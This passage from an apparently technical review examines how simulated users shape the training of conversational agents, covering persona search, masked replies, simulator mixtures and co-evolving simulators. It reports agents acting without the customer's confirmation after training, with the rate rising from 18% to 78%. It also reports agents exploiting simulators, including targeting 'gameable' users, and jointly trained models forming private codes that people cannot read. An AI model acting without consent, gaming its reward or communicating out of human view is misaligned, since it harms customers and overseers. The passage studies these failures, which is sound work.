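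$$\text{err}(F,H) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\min_{f \in F}\lVert h-f\rVert + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\min_{h \in H}\lVert f-h\rVert$$

The first term grows when some real users have no persona near them, and the second grows when a persona resembles no real user. If $d$ is the average distance between two real conversations, then

$$\text{coverage} = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\text{err}(F,H)}{2d}\right)$$

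The search maximises a weighted average of the two scores. In each round, a language model edits the program after reading its scores and a critique of its most and least human-like conversations. An archive keeps the best program found at each combination of human-likeness and coverage, which stops the search from settling on one style too soon. During the search, the number of personas per task rises from five to ten, and the weight on coverage rises with it. The search runs for at most 70 rounds and returns the program that did best on validation tasks.

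In the retail section of τ²-bench, with a Qwen model as the user, the search raised human-likeness from 0.11 to 0.78 and coverage from 0.05 to 0.60. Simply asking a language model for ten personas reached only 0.29 for human-likeness and 0.10 for coverage. The search found personas that caused friction even when the initial traits were all cooperative (polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient).

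A search of this kind can exploit its scorer, much as an agent can exploit a simulator. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, the final personas scored 0.990 for human-likeness, and real people scored 0.989. But on a separate measure, which compared average behaviour on the same 19 features, the personas scored 49.7%, against 81.4% for real people. The classifier evidently no longer detected the remaining differences.

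Human judges provide a better check because the search could not optimise against them. Sixteen people read 87 retail conversations without knowing who had played the customer. They thought the customer was human in 80.4% of judgements when a simulator with one of these personas played the part, 80.0% when a real person did and 46.5% when the default simulator did. The gap between the two simulators is large, though the sample is small.

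Making a simulated customer seem human can change the task. In one sample task, the customer wants to exchange a jacket for a red one with a half zip. One persona has instructions to "forget" the half zip and mistype its e-mail address. Two other personas have profiles that mark them as forthcoming, but their instructions are to withhold information. The prompt also requires the customer's goal to stay the same, so the simulator has to reconcile that requirement with the persona's instructions.

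### The live study

To test whether these users are better for training agents, the researchers trained two copies of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 to imitate successful conversations. One copy learned only from conversations with the default simulator, while the other learned from a mixture of those and conversations with the new personas. Both received the same amount of data and 48 updates.

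Both agents learned by imitation, so neither searched for behaviour that raised its reward with a simulator. The comparison therefore tests whether varied simulated users prepare an agent for real people, but it provides little evidence about whether that variety prevents the agent from exploiting a simulator.

Both agents attempted 40 retail tasks with four kinds of difficult simulated user designed by another group. Average success rose from 21.3% to 25.0%. Most of the gain came from users who kept second-guessing what had been said. Success with them rose from 27.5% to 40.0%, but it didn't change with impatient or incoherent users.

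They then recruited 36 people, who completed 239 chats on 30 retail and airline tasks without knowing which agent they were talking to. The agent trained only with the default simulator handled 116 of the chats, and the other agent handled 123.

| | Default simulator only | New personas included |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Participant reported an unwanted action | 18.6% | 10.2% |
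| Tool calls per chat | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The headline gain of 23% is relative to the baseline success rate of 29.5%; the absolute gain is 6.9 percentage points. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* gives no confidence interval for this difference. Treating the chats as independent gives a rough 95% interval from −5 to +19 points, so chance could account for the gain. When the agents were compared within each task, the new personas roughly doubled the odds of success (an estimated odds ratio of 2.06), but the paper gives no interval for this estimate either. The raw percentages imply an odds ratio of about 1.4.

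The design of the study may also have favoured the agent trained with the new personas. At each turn, participants saw two suggestion cards written by a language model. One suggested a cooperative move, and the other suggested doubting, withholding or pushing back. Participants typed their own words and could ignore the cards, but the cards probably prompted some of the resistance that the agents met. The new personas had provided this kind of resistance in training.

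The live study also did not include an agent trained with hand-written personas, so it suggests that more varied users helped but cannot show that people benefited from the search in particular.

### Masking what the user says

*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao et al., October 2026) found no such benefit. Bao and colleagues wanted users who were weaker in one controlled respect, and first varied the size of the simulator. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen agent with either gpt-oss-20b or the larger gpt-oss-120b as the user, then tested each agent with both simulators.

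After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better than the other with the simulator it had trained with. The agent trained with the smaller model led by 3.9 points when that model played the user, and the agent trained with the larger model led by 8.8 points when the larger model did. After eight passes, neither agent had this advantage. The agent trained with the larger model led by 3 points when the smaller model played the user, and the two agents tied at 44.1% when the larger model did. Simulator exploitation would produce an early advantage like this, but Bao and colleagues trained each agent only once, and scores varied by several points between evaluations. They concluded that size does not give a stable ranking of simulators as training partners.

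They turned to masking instead. A program splits each of the simulator's replies into sentences and replaces each sentence with the word "inaudible" with probability 0, 0.2 or 0.4. For example, a customer might ask to return a water bottle, give the order number, and request a refund to their card, and the agent would see everything except the order number. At 0.4, a three-sentence reply reaches the agent intact about one time in five. The simulator receives no information about which sentences were masked. Masking doesn't change its knowledge, goals or behaviour, or the task and the reward.

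With gpt-oss-120b as the user throughout, the 4-billion-parameter agent achieved these success rates in the retail section of τ²-bench:

| Masking during training | Tested at 0 | Tested at 0.2 | Tested at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 40.5% | 32.0% |
| None | 53.9% | 51.0% | 41.2% |
| 0.2 | 45.1% | 39.2% | 40.2% |
| 0.4 | 47.1% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Mixture of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 51.0% | 44.1% | 43.1% |
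| Rising gradually from 0 to 0.4 | 52.9% | 44.1% | 42.2% |

Training with users masked at a fixed rate did not help, even when the test users were masked in the same way. Bao and colleagues compared both agents trained at fixed rates with the agent trained on complete replies, at four points in training and all three test rates. The agent trained on complete replies scored higher in 22 of the 24 comparisons, and the average difference was 7.2 points. The comparisons aren't independent, since they come from only three training runs. At the heaviest masking, the agents trained with the mixture and the gradual schedule scored one or two points higher than the agent trained on complete replies, which is well within the noise.

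The other experiments were less one-sided. On ToolWOZ, a benchmark of restaurant, hotel, train and attraction bookings, the 4-billion-parameter agents differed by at most about 3 points when tested with masking at 0.4, less than the 6-point spread between repeated runs of a single set-up. On τ²-bench, a smaller, 2-billion-parameter agent did 4 to 6 points better after training with masking at 0.4 than after training on complete replies, but this difference was also within the noise. Masking did not reliably help, but the evidence that it does harm comes mainly from one model on one benchmark.

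Bao and colleagues suggest that agents don't keep track of which requirement is still open, though they treat their direct evidence for this as tentative. Failing to ask for missing information does not seem to be the main problem. When masking removed an identifying detail on τ²-bench, such as an order number, the agent asked for it 76% of the time, and 94% of these gaps closed. On ToolWOZ, a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the agent ask five times as often after a masked turn, but success did not clearly change.

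### Giving credit to single turns

GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. If an agent asks for a missing date and then fails at something else, the update discourages the useful question along with the mistake. Bao and colleagues designed STAGPO (State-Grouped Policy Optimization) to credit the two separately.

Before each action, the agent writes a short note, hidden from the user, on what the task needs, what is still missing and what its latest tool calls returned. The training program then looks for turns in different attempts at the same task whose notes describe the same situation. Each such turn earns extra credit according to how well its conversation ended compared with the others in that situation:

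$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \text{clip}\left(\frac{\gamma^{\,T_i-t}R_i-\bar{G}}{\sigma},\,-3,\,3\right)$$

Here $A_i$ is the usual GRPO advantage of attempt $i$, $R_i$ its reward, $T_i$ its length and $t$ the turn. The discount $\gamma = 0.95$ favours turns that lead to success sooner, $\bar{G}$ is the average discounted reward in the matching group, and $\sigma$ is the spread of rewards on the task. In a constructed example, three attempts reach a point where the agent knows everything about a restaurant booking except the day. Two ask for the day and succeed, while the third books without it and fails, and the advantage of its booking turn falls from −1 to −2.09.

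After training at a masking rate of 0.4, the smaller agent succeeded with equally masked users on ToolWOZ 76.8% of the time with STAGPO and 72.0% with GRPO. For the larger agent the figures were 81.5% and 74.8%. STAGPO also beat GRPO when both trained on complete replies, so it is partly just a better learning method. Whether it makes practice with masked users worthwhile is a separate question, which a comparison of agents that all trained with STAGPO can answer. These are their success rates when tested at 0.4:

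| Benchmark and agent size | Trained on complete replies | Trained at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| ToolWOZ, 2 billion | 72.9% | 76.8% |
| ToolWOZ, 4 billion | 80.8% | 81.5% |
| τ²-bench, 2 billion | 29.2% | 40.6% |
| τ²-bench, 4 billion | 39.6% | 42.7% |

All four differences favour practice with masked users, although only the first is based on repeated training runs, and the second is negligible. The harder users brought no dependable gain under GRPO, but the same users became useful once the agent could learn from individual turns. STAGPO depends on a short warm-up in which the agent imitates 33 of its own successful conversations. Without this warm-up, the smaller agent scored 67.1% on ToolWOZ, below GRPO.

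### Why one kind of variety helped and the other did not

Personas and masking require different behaviour from an agent. When a customer gives out one fact at a time, an agent does better by asking for one fact at a time. Masking removes sentences at the same positions in every attempt at a task, whatever the agent does, so the agent can only recover the missing information afterwards. If the missing fact makes all eight attempts fail, their rewards are equal and GRPO gets no training signal from them.

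The unfinished messages in the experiment by Shim and colleagues resemble masking, except that the user later supplies whatever was cut off. Practice with those users did help. It seems to matter whether the agent can still get the information its reward depends on. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because agents in the masking study recovered most lost identifiers, and the unrecovered ones accounted for only about one point of the 12.7-point drop that masking caused for the agent trained on complete replies.

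The learning method also differed. In both studies that reported gains, agents learned by imitating successful conversations. A conversation in which the customer never mentioned the half zip would have failed and been removed from the data, so the remaining examples with difficult users were ones an agent had handled well. In the masking study, small agents had to discover how to handle such users by trial and error. Nobody has yet trained the same agent by the same method with both personas and masking, which would show how much each difference matters.

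The masking results are also relevant to the LOGIGEN temperature experiment, where noise alone may have been enough to stop the agent from exploiting the simulator. Masking adds noise but no realism, and it did not help under GRPO. But Bao and colleagues used the same language model as the user for training and testing in their main experiments, so those experiments would not have shown a benefit against simulator exploitation.

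Success rates may also fail to capture some of what agents learn from difficult users. When masking hid the customer's "yes" to a proposed change, the 4-billion-parameter agent went ahead anyway 18% of the time before training and 78% of the time after training on complete replies. The reward depended only on the final state of the database, so the agent lost nothing by acting without permission if it guessed right. Real customers do mind, and in the live study unwanted actions fell from 18.6% to 10.2% of chats, a larger change than the gain in task success.

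## Does it help to mix simulators built from different models or data?

A persona changes a simulator's instructions, but the same language model still interprets them. If a phrase makes that model recite its whole script when it plays an impatient customer, the phrase will probably also work when it plays a friendly one. A simulator built on another model, or from hand-written rules, may not have this flaw, and it may do things the first simulator never does because it learned from different data. Correlated errors limit what a population can achieve, and mixing such simulators should reduce that correlation. But the one conversational experiment that compared a mixture with each of its members found only a small advantage over the best member, and language models from different companies share many of their errors.

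### Six simulators for one restaurant task

The early evidence predates simulators based on large language models. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, built six simulators of people looking for a restaurant. Each simulator chose the user's next action, such as asking for a phone number, and then put it into words. Three chose actions using hand-written rules, and three learned to choose them from 1,310 human conversations. The simulators produced the wording from templates, sentences retrieved from real users' messages, or a neural network.

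The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate dialogue system with each of the six simulators. They tested every system in 200 conversations with each simulator, then had 100 crowdworkers try each system and report whether it had solved their problem. The simulator columns below show averages over the three simulators of each type. The last column counts "partially solved" as half.

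| Simulator used in training | Success with rule-based simulators | Success with learned simulators | Solved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 74.7% | 89.3% | 81.4% |
| Rules, retrieved sentences | 94.5% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| Rules, generated sentences | 84.2% | 92.2% | 90.4% |
| Learned, templates | 29.7% | 93.5% | 78.1% |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 27.7% | 86.8% | 82.3% |
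| Learned, single network | 21.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% |

Systems trained with rule-based simulators also worked with learned ones, but the reverse was not true. Shi and colleagues traced this to how often the simulated users asked whether there were other options. The rules made them ask, while the learned simulators followed the most common paths in their data and seldom did, so systems trained with learned simulators had little practice at answering. A persona would probably not have closed this gap, because describing a user as impatient doesn't teach a simulator to ask a question it has barely learned to ask.

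The simulator that trained the best system used hand-written rules for its decisions and real users' sentences for its wording. Volunteers who rated simulated conversations gave it 3.74 overall, lower than the 4.74 they gave the learned simulator with templates, which trained a worse system.

Tests with unfamiliar simulators also overstated how often a system would fail with people. The system trained with the learned simulator that retrieved its sentences succeeded in 57% of conversations across all six simulators, but people gave it a success rate of 82%. The simulator results correctly identified the best two systems and the worst one, but not the order of the three in between.

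### Training with several simulators at once

In *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used the same simulators to train one dialogue system with several simulated users at once, an approach they call MUST. They trained it with two rule-based simulators (one with templates, one with retrieved sentences), the learned simulator with templates, and a new simulator based on a small GPT-2 model. They kept the other three for testing.

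They treated the choice of simulator as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of dividing a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each simulator is a machine, and the payout is how much the agent improves by practising with it. The payout changes during training, because an agent gains less from a simulator it has already mastered and may forget how to handle one it hasn't practised with recently.

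For the first 40,000 of 100,000 training conversations, the program draws simulators with equal probability. After that, it pauses every 2,000 conversations and tests the agent 200 times with each simulator. If $\bar{x}_j$ is the success rate with simulator $j$, $T_j$ the number of times the program has drawn that simulator, and $t$ the number of conversations so far, the new probabilities $p_j$ come from

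$$\hat{x}_j = \bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{T_j}}, \qquad z_j = \frac{1}{\hat{x}_j - \tau \min_i \bar{x}_i}, \qquad p_j = \frac{z_j}{\sum_i z_i}$$

with $\tau = 0.75$. A low success rate makes the denominator of $z_j$ small and the probability large. Suppose the agent succeeds with the four simulators 90%, 50%, 95% and 80% of the time. Without the square-root term, the simulator at 50% would get 57% of the next conversations, and the others 12% to 17% each.

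In an ordinary bandit algorithm, the square-root term makes rarely played machines more likely to be chosen. Here it is in a denominator, so it makes rarely drawn simulators slightly less likely to be chosen. The term also enlarges every denominator, which evens out the probabilities. After 10,000 draws of each simulator, it would reduce the 57% in the example to about 52%.

In the actual run, the program drew the rule-based simulator with retrieved sentences 45.1% of the time, and this was also the simulator the agent took longest to master. The final success rates were:

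| Training partner | All seven simulators | Three unseen simulators | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 81.4% | 80.7% | 76% |
| Rules, retrieved sentences | 91.7% | 92.3% | 84% |
| Learned, templates | 63.6% | 72.3% | 34% |
| GPT-2 simulator | 76.6% | 81.8% | 58% |
| One GPT-2 simulator trained on pooled conversations | 90.0% | 91.3% | 90% |
| All four, equal probabilities | 92.4% | 93.4% | 92% |
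| All four, bandit probabilities | 92.9% | 94.7% | 92% |

The mixture beat the best single simulator by 1.2 points across all seven simulators, but with 200 conversations per pairing, sampling error alone is about two points either way. Its 2.4-point gain with unseen simulators came entirely from one of them, the learned simulator with a single network, where success rose from 82% to 90%.

The unseen simulators were also similar to the ones used in training. Each shared its decision-making method with a simulator in the training set, and the GPT-2 simulator had been trained partly on conversations produced by one of the three test simulators. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how the agent would do with an unrelated kind of user.

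The measured advantage is larger with people but uncertain, because only five volunteers took part, each holding ten conversations with each system. The system trained with the mixture succeeded in 46 of 50 conversations, and the one trained with the best single simulator succeeded in 42. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −5 to +21 points. Success rates also depend heavily on who judges them. The system trained with the learned simulator and templates scored 34% here, while a system trained with the same simulator scored 78% with the crowdworkers in the earlier study.

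One row of the table suggests that a developer may not need several simulators to benefit from varied data. Liu and colleagues pooled conversations from different simulators with the human ones and trained a single GPT-2 simulator on them. The system trained with that simulator scored 90% with people, only one conversation in 50 behind the system trained with the full mixture. Across the seven simulators, however, it did slightly worse than the system trained with the best single simulator.

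The choice of simulators mattered more than their number. Leaving out the rule-based simulator with retrieved sentences and training with the other three gave an average of 85.4%, well below the 91.7% from training with the omitted simulator alone. The system trained with those three succeeded only about 55% of the time when the omitted simulator played the user. Adding a fifth simulator to the original four, closely related to one of them, left the average almost unchanged at 92.6%. Adding a simulator helps when it does something the others don't, and training with one broad simulator can work better than training with several narrow ones.

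The agent also had to keep training with all the simulators. When Liu and colleagues trained it with one after another, its success rate with the rule-based simulator that used retrieved sentences fell from 93.0% to 47.5% as it trained with the next two. Drawing from all the simulators throughout training prevented most of this forgetting. The agent learned faster when the bandit chose the simulators than when each was equally likely to be chosen, but both versions scored 92% with people.

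### Adapting to different simulated users

An agent can also learn to treat different simulated users differently. *Sim2Rec* (2023) trained a recommendation policy for the ride-hailing company DiDi, using a set of simulators to represent different patterns of behaviour among drivers, who were the simulated users. It taught the policy to infer a driver's pattern from their responses and adjust its recommendations accordingly. A conversational agent could likewise learn to use a trick only on the simulators where it works, just as Llama learned to encourage harmful habits only in gameable users.

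### Six models playing the same persona

Some agents trained with a single language model as the user also work with other models in that role. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained agents to make sales calls for a food-delivery company, for example to persuade restaurant owners to join a paid promotion. One Qwen model played every user in training, with 10,000 personas. Each persona had several hidden concerns, such as worries about money, and the user could become meaningfully more willing to agree only if the agent resolved them.

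The researchers then tested the agents on the restaurant task with six user models that weren't used in training. Acceptance rose with all six, by an average of 15.5 percentage points over the untrained agent for a 4-billion-parameter agent and 13.8 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Evidently, an agent doesn't always need to train with several model families to improve with new ones.

Zhang and colleagues did not train an agent with a mixture, so the result doesn't show that one would have been useless. They also gave the agent unusual help alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, by showing a copy of it the user's hidden concerns and training the agent to imitate the copy's choices. The six test users were new in only one respect and followed the same persona scheme as the training user. A flaw in that scheme, such as users who give in too readily once the agent names their concern, would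 therefore have helped the agent with all six.

The size of the gain depended on which model simulated the user. In the main test on the same task, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the user, the smaller agent's acceptance rate rose 26.1 points, from 20.2% to 46.3%. This is well above the six-model average, so a developer who had tested with Claude alone would have expected too large a gain with other models.

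The six models also differed greatly in strictness, although they had identical personas and instructions. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, accepted almost nothing from the untrained agents. Using different models therefore adds variety that a persona prompt does not control, but the comparison does not show which of them, if any, is as hard to persuade as a real restaurant owner.

These differences make it harder to mix simulators. With GRPO, all the attempts in a group would need the same simulator model and persona, and a simulator so strict that every attempt fails would provide no training signal.

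Liu and colleagues' bandit would make this worse. Suppose that after 10,000 conversations with each of four simulators, an agent succeeds 1% of the time with a strict one and 30% of the time with each of the others. The formula would give the strict simulator about 70% of the next conversations, and the agent would fail nearly all of them. Choosing each simulator with equal probability would waste fewer conversations, and a developer could also leave the strict simulator out until the agent had improved.

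### How independent are different language models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

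Models from the same company agreed more often, but on the second leaderboard the difference was only 2.2 percentage points after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more than company, and the more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even when they came from different companies. A developer who builds a population from the best available models may therefore get less variety than they would expect from the list of companies.

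Some of the agreement may come from the questions themselves, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A user simulator also writes open-ended messages instead of choosing from a list. Kim and colleagues included one task closer to this, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They subtracted human ratings from each model's ratings and correlated the differences between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65.

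If simulators' errors were that closely correlated, averaging ten simulators would remove only about 32% of the variance of a single simulator's error, and no number could remove more than 35%. The true correlation for simulators could be lower, because any quirk in the human ratings appears as an error in every model and raises the measured correlation.

Evidence from open-ended writing supports the same conclusion but is more disputed. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's answers did. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined how similar a model's answers are to each other and to those of other models.

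*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that this work compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which is too weak a baseline because answers to one prompt are bound to look somewhat alike. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still exceeded the threshold for counting as similar. The critique also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse, which is encouraging for personas. It does not settle whether the models are unusually alike.

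*MIMESIS* provides a more direct measurement for user simulators. It reports how often one fixed agent, based on GPT-5.5, succeeded on τ-bench with different users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people, and between 82.4% and 84.4% of the time with three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the user. All three models made the task about 20 points too easy and differed from each other by only two points, so averaging over them would leave almost all of the error in overall difficulty. They may still make the task too easy in different ways, which a success rate can't show.

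Two small Qwen models had the opposite error, with success rates of about 48%. Mixing them with the leading models could bring the average success rate close to the human rate, but it would do this by combining users who are too easy with users who are too hard. An agent trained with that mixture might never encounter a user who behaves like a real customer.

Research on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, offers a parallel. The language model can exploit one reward model's errors, so researchers have tried averaging several. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such ensembles reduced exploitation. Reward models that differed from the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, worked better than those that differed only in the final fine-tuning. This favours simulators built on different base models over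 variants of one. But some exploits still worked against the more varied ensembles, because all the members made similar mistakes.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained a language-model agent with frozen simulators from several model families at once and tested it with another family. Zeng and colleagues left the idea to future work. Yu and colleagues train with a population of simulators, but they update the simulators too. *Not Every User Says It All* includes a small study of simulator size that compared two models from one family as separate training partners, without mixing them.

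Such an experiment would have to compare the mixture with each of its simulators used alone for the same number of conversations. Otherwise, a good result might only mean that the mixture contained one good simulator, as may have happened in the restaurant task. The test users should include real people and a model not closely related to any used in training, because a test with another leading model as the customer would not reveal the leniency that the leading models share.

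## How can one simulator be updated alongside the agent, and what can go wrong?

A simulator fitted to conversations with an earlier agent has learned how people reacted to that agent. As training changes the agent, the simulator can become wrong about how people would react to it. Adding more frozen simulators fitted to the same conversations doesn't help. A co-evolving simulator can in principle adapt as the agent changes, but whether it stays useful depends largely on the signal used to update it.

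### How a simulator goes out of date

Developers often want a simulator to play a particular kind of user. A common method is to have a language model read each full recorded conversation and label the user, for example as easily frustrated, and then to train the simulator on the labeled conversations. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllable User Simulation* that the agent in those conversations may have caused the frustration by answering poorly. A simulator given this label will write angry messages even to an agent that answers perfectly, because the label contains information about how the recorded conversation ended.

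In one example, shoppers buy one item 80% of the time when a shopping assistant recommends it, and another item 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each item equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. A simulator that uses those records to label each user as a buyer or non-buyer makes half of its users buyers. A new agent that always recommends the better item would sell to 80% of real shoppers, but still to only 50% of simulated ones.

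The mismatch grows as the conversation goes on. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of the user's message at turn $t$ under real behaviour with the new agent, divided by its probability under the simulator. Multiplying these ratios over $T$ turns gives $W_T$, the weight that would correct a simulated conversation for the mismatch. If the variance of $\rho_t$ is at least $\eta$ at every turn, then

$$\text{Var}(W_T) \ge (1+\eta)^T - 1$$

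With $\eta = 0.2$, this lower bound is 0.2 after one turn, 1.5 after five and 5.2 after ten. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this geometric growth "controllability collapse". As the bound grows, a few conversations dominate any corrected estimate.

One study of conversations about buying shoes trained simulators on nine shopping assistants and tested them with four others. With a very terse assistant, real users wrote 11.7 words per turn, while the standard simulator wrote 25.4 and expressed negative feelings more than twice as often as real users did. Across the four test assistants, the variance of the simulator's total word count was 1.76 times the human figure in two-turn conversations and 7.19 times in conversations of six turns or more.

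This supports updating less than it first appears to, because the theorem applies to simulators conditioned on labels from whole conversations, and the fixes changed what information the simulator received, not how often it was retrained. One version re-estimated the user's state at each turn and read the assistant's instructions. It wrote 11.8 words per turn with the terse assistant, and its variance stayed within 7% of the human figure. A developer may therefore be able to keep a simulator current by describing the new agent to it. In reinforcement learning, however, the agent's behaviour changes while its instructions stay the same, so someone would have to keep rewriting the description to match what the agent does.

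### Searching for the simulator's errors

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proposes retraining the simulator wherever an agent could exploit it. Let $J(\pi,\sigma)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns with simulator $\sigma$, and $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ what it earns in reality. The objective is

$$\min_{\sigma}\,\max_{\pi}\,\left\lvert J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J(\pi,\sigma)\right\rvert$$

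A policy searches for the largest gap between simulated and real reward, and the simulator learns to reduce that gap. A simulator that is accurate on average can still have a large gap if a policy can keep returning to the one situation the simulator gets wrong.

Nobody can try every policy, so the paper bounds the largest gap instead. It defines an "Error-MDP", a copy of the real environment in which the reward at each step is the size of the simulator's error there. The paper proves that the largest gap is at most a constant times the most reward any policy could collect in this copy. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore search for exploitable errors. In each round, the resulting policy collects real data where the error is large, and the simulator is retrained on that data.

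On five simulated robot and pendulum tasks, this method reduced the error in the most sensitive situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20, compared with ordinary fitting to data that under-represented those situations. On the pendulum, the average error rose because the simulator became less accurate in easy situations as it became more accurate in difficult ones. In a further test on four control tasks, policies trained only in the final simulator did nearly as well as possible in the real environment, while policies trained in an ordinarily fitted simulator failed on three of the four.

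Both methods took a million steps in the real environment to build their simulators. In conversation, each step would be a person's reply, often to a message that no deployed agent has ever sent, so developers usually update user simulators with signals that are easier to collect.

### Three update signals

In each set-up below, the agent learns to increase its task reward, $J(\pi,\sigma)$, but the simulator's training objective varies.

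| Update signal | What the simulator maximises | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared task reward | $J(\pi,\sigma)$, the same as the agent | Private conventions |
| Adversarial reward | $-J(\pi,\sigma)$, so that it exposes failures | Impossible users, cycling |
| Realism reward | Resemblance to human users | Tricks that fool the judge, human data that cover only past agents |

Researchers use "co-evolution" for any of these arrangements and for others. In *EAU* (2026), it means that a separate "meta-agent" studies the training records and edits the simulator's program, which need not be a learned model. *MIMESIS* also trains its simulator by reinforcement learning but freezes it before the agent starts to learn, so its simulator does not co-evolve. Readers can infer little about a system's likely weaknesses from the label unless the developer also states the reward.

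### Shared reward and private conventions

With a shared reward, both models work towards the same objective:

$$\max_{\pi,\,\sigma}\; J(\pi,\sigma)$$

Suppose the simulated director at the travel desk earns a reward whenever the agent makes the right booking. The director could then open with "Good morning" to mean business class and "Hello" to mean economy, as long as the agent learned the same code. This is a private convention, which works between two models trained together and fails with anyone else. Any code the two models share, including ordinary English, scores equally well on the objective.

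Researchers observed this in 2019 and 2020, in networks far smaller than today's language models, and called it language drift. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) chained two translation models, one translating French into English and the other translating that English into German. Both had already learned from human translations. Joint training then rewarded them only for the German, so the English in the middle could change freely.

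The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second model trained further | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both models trained on the task reward | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Task reward plus a reward for fluent English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| The same, plus a reward for matching a picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

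Joint training raised the German score by 8 points and lowered the English score by 15. Training only the second model produced about three quarters of the German gain without any drift.

A speaker and listener can also develop a private convention even when their messages are fluent and accurate. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, had a speaker model describe one of two cartoon scenes so that a listener model could pick it out. In one experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the scene, so every message was correct English and true of the picture. The researchers varied which parts of the two models could change during joint training, then replaced the trained listener with people.

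| Parts changed by joint training | Correct choices, trained listener | Correct choices, people |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's caption chooser | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Caption chooser and the speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Caption chooser and both models' image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The more the two models could adapt to each other, the better they did together and the worse the speaker did with people. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People had to guess, but the trained listener picked the right scene. It had evidently learned to associate the caption with some other difference between the scenes, perhaps the colour of the hat or the brightness of the image.

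The most extreme result came from a speaker that learned only from the shared reward, without any human language. Its trained listener was right 98% of the time, but people interpreting the same speaker were right 50% of the time, which is chance.

### Keeping the language human

The simplest remedy is a penalty for leaving human language. Lee and colleagues added the probability of the English message under a separate language model to the first translator's reward:

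$$R = \log p(\text{German} \mid \text{English}) + \beta \log p_{\text{LM}}(\text{English})$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much fluency counts. Adding the fluency term restored most of the English and also improved the German. But a fluent message can still have nothing to do with its subject, which Lee and colleagues illustrate with a sentence about democracy used to mean two elephants and a lion. They therefore added a similar term for how well the message matched a picture of the scene, which raised the English score by about 2 more points.

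Another kind of penalty is based on how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those it started with, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. When Lazaridou and colleagues applied it to a speaker that wrote its own captions, people's success rose from 62% to 69%, still below the 78% the same speaker had scored with people before any task training.

Mixed supervised training keeps showing the model human text while it learns the task. It minimises

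$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{human}}$$

where $L_{\text{human}}$ is the model's error in predicting the human examples it first learned from. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tested this on the translation chain and found a trade-off. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the German improved by 11.8 points, but the English drifted. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 or 5 stopped the drift but gave up some of the improvement in German.

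Their own method, seeded iterated learning, separates learning the task from learning the language:

1. Copy the current models, and train the copies together on the task for a limited time.
2. Have the copied sender write messages for a new set of examples.
3. Train the original sender, which has not drifted, to imitate those messages for a limited time.
4. Let the original receiver adjust to the updated sender, and start again.

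The short imitation phase acts as a filter, because a model picks up regular patterns from a few examples more easily than quirks. After most rounds of imitation, the sender's English was more probable under a separate language model than the English it had copied. The method raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its starting level, while plain joint training in the same experiment gained 11.3 points in German and lost 10.2 in English. When the researchers switched partway to plain joint training, the English deteriorated quickly, so a developer would have to keep applying the method.

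*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) then found that English suddenly collapses after about 150,000 steps of mixed supervised training. A larger $\alpha$ only delayed the collapse. Around the time it happened, the two parts of the loss began pushing the model's weights in opposite directions. Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, but its models became worse at predicting what people write. Using the mixed loss for the copies in step 1 also avoided the collapse and gave the best English score of the methods compared.

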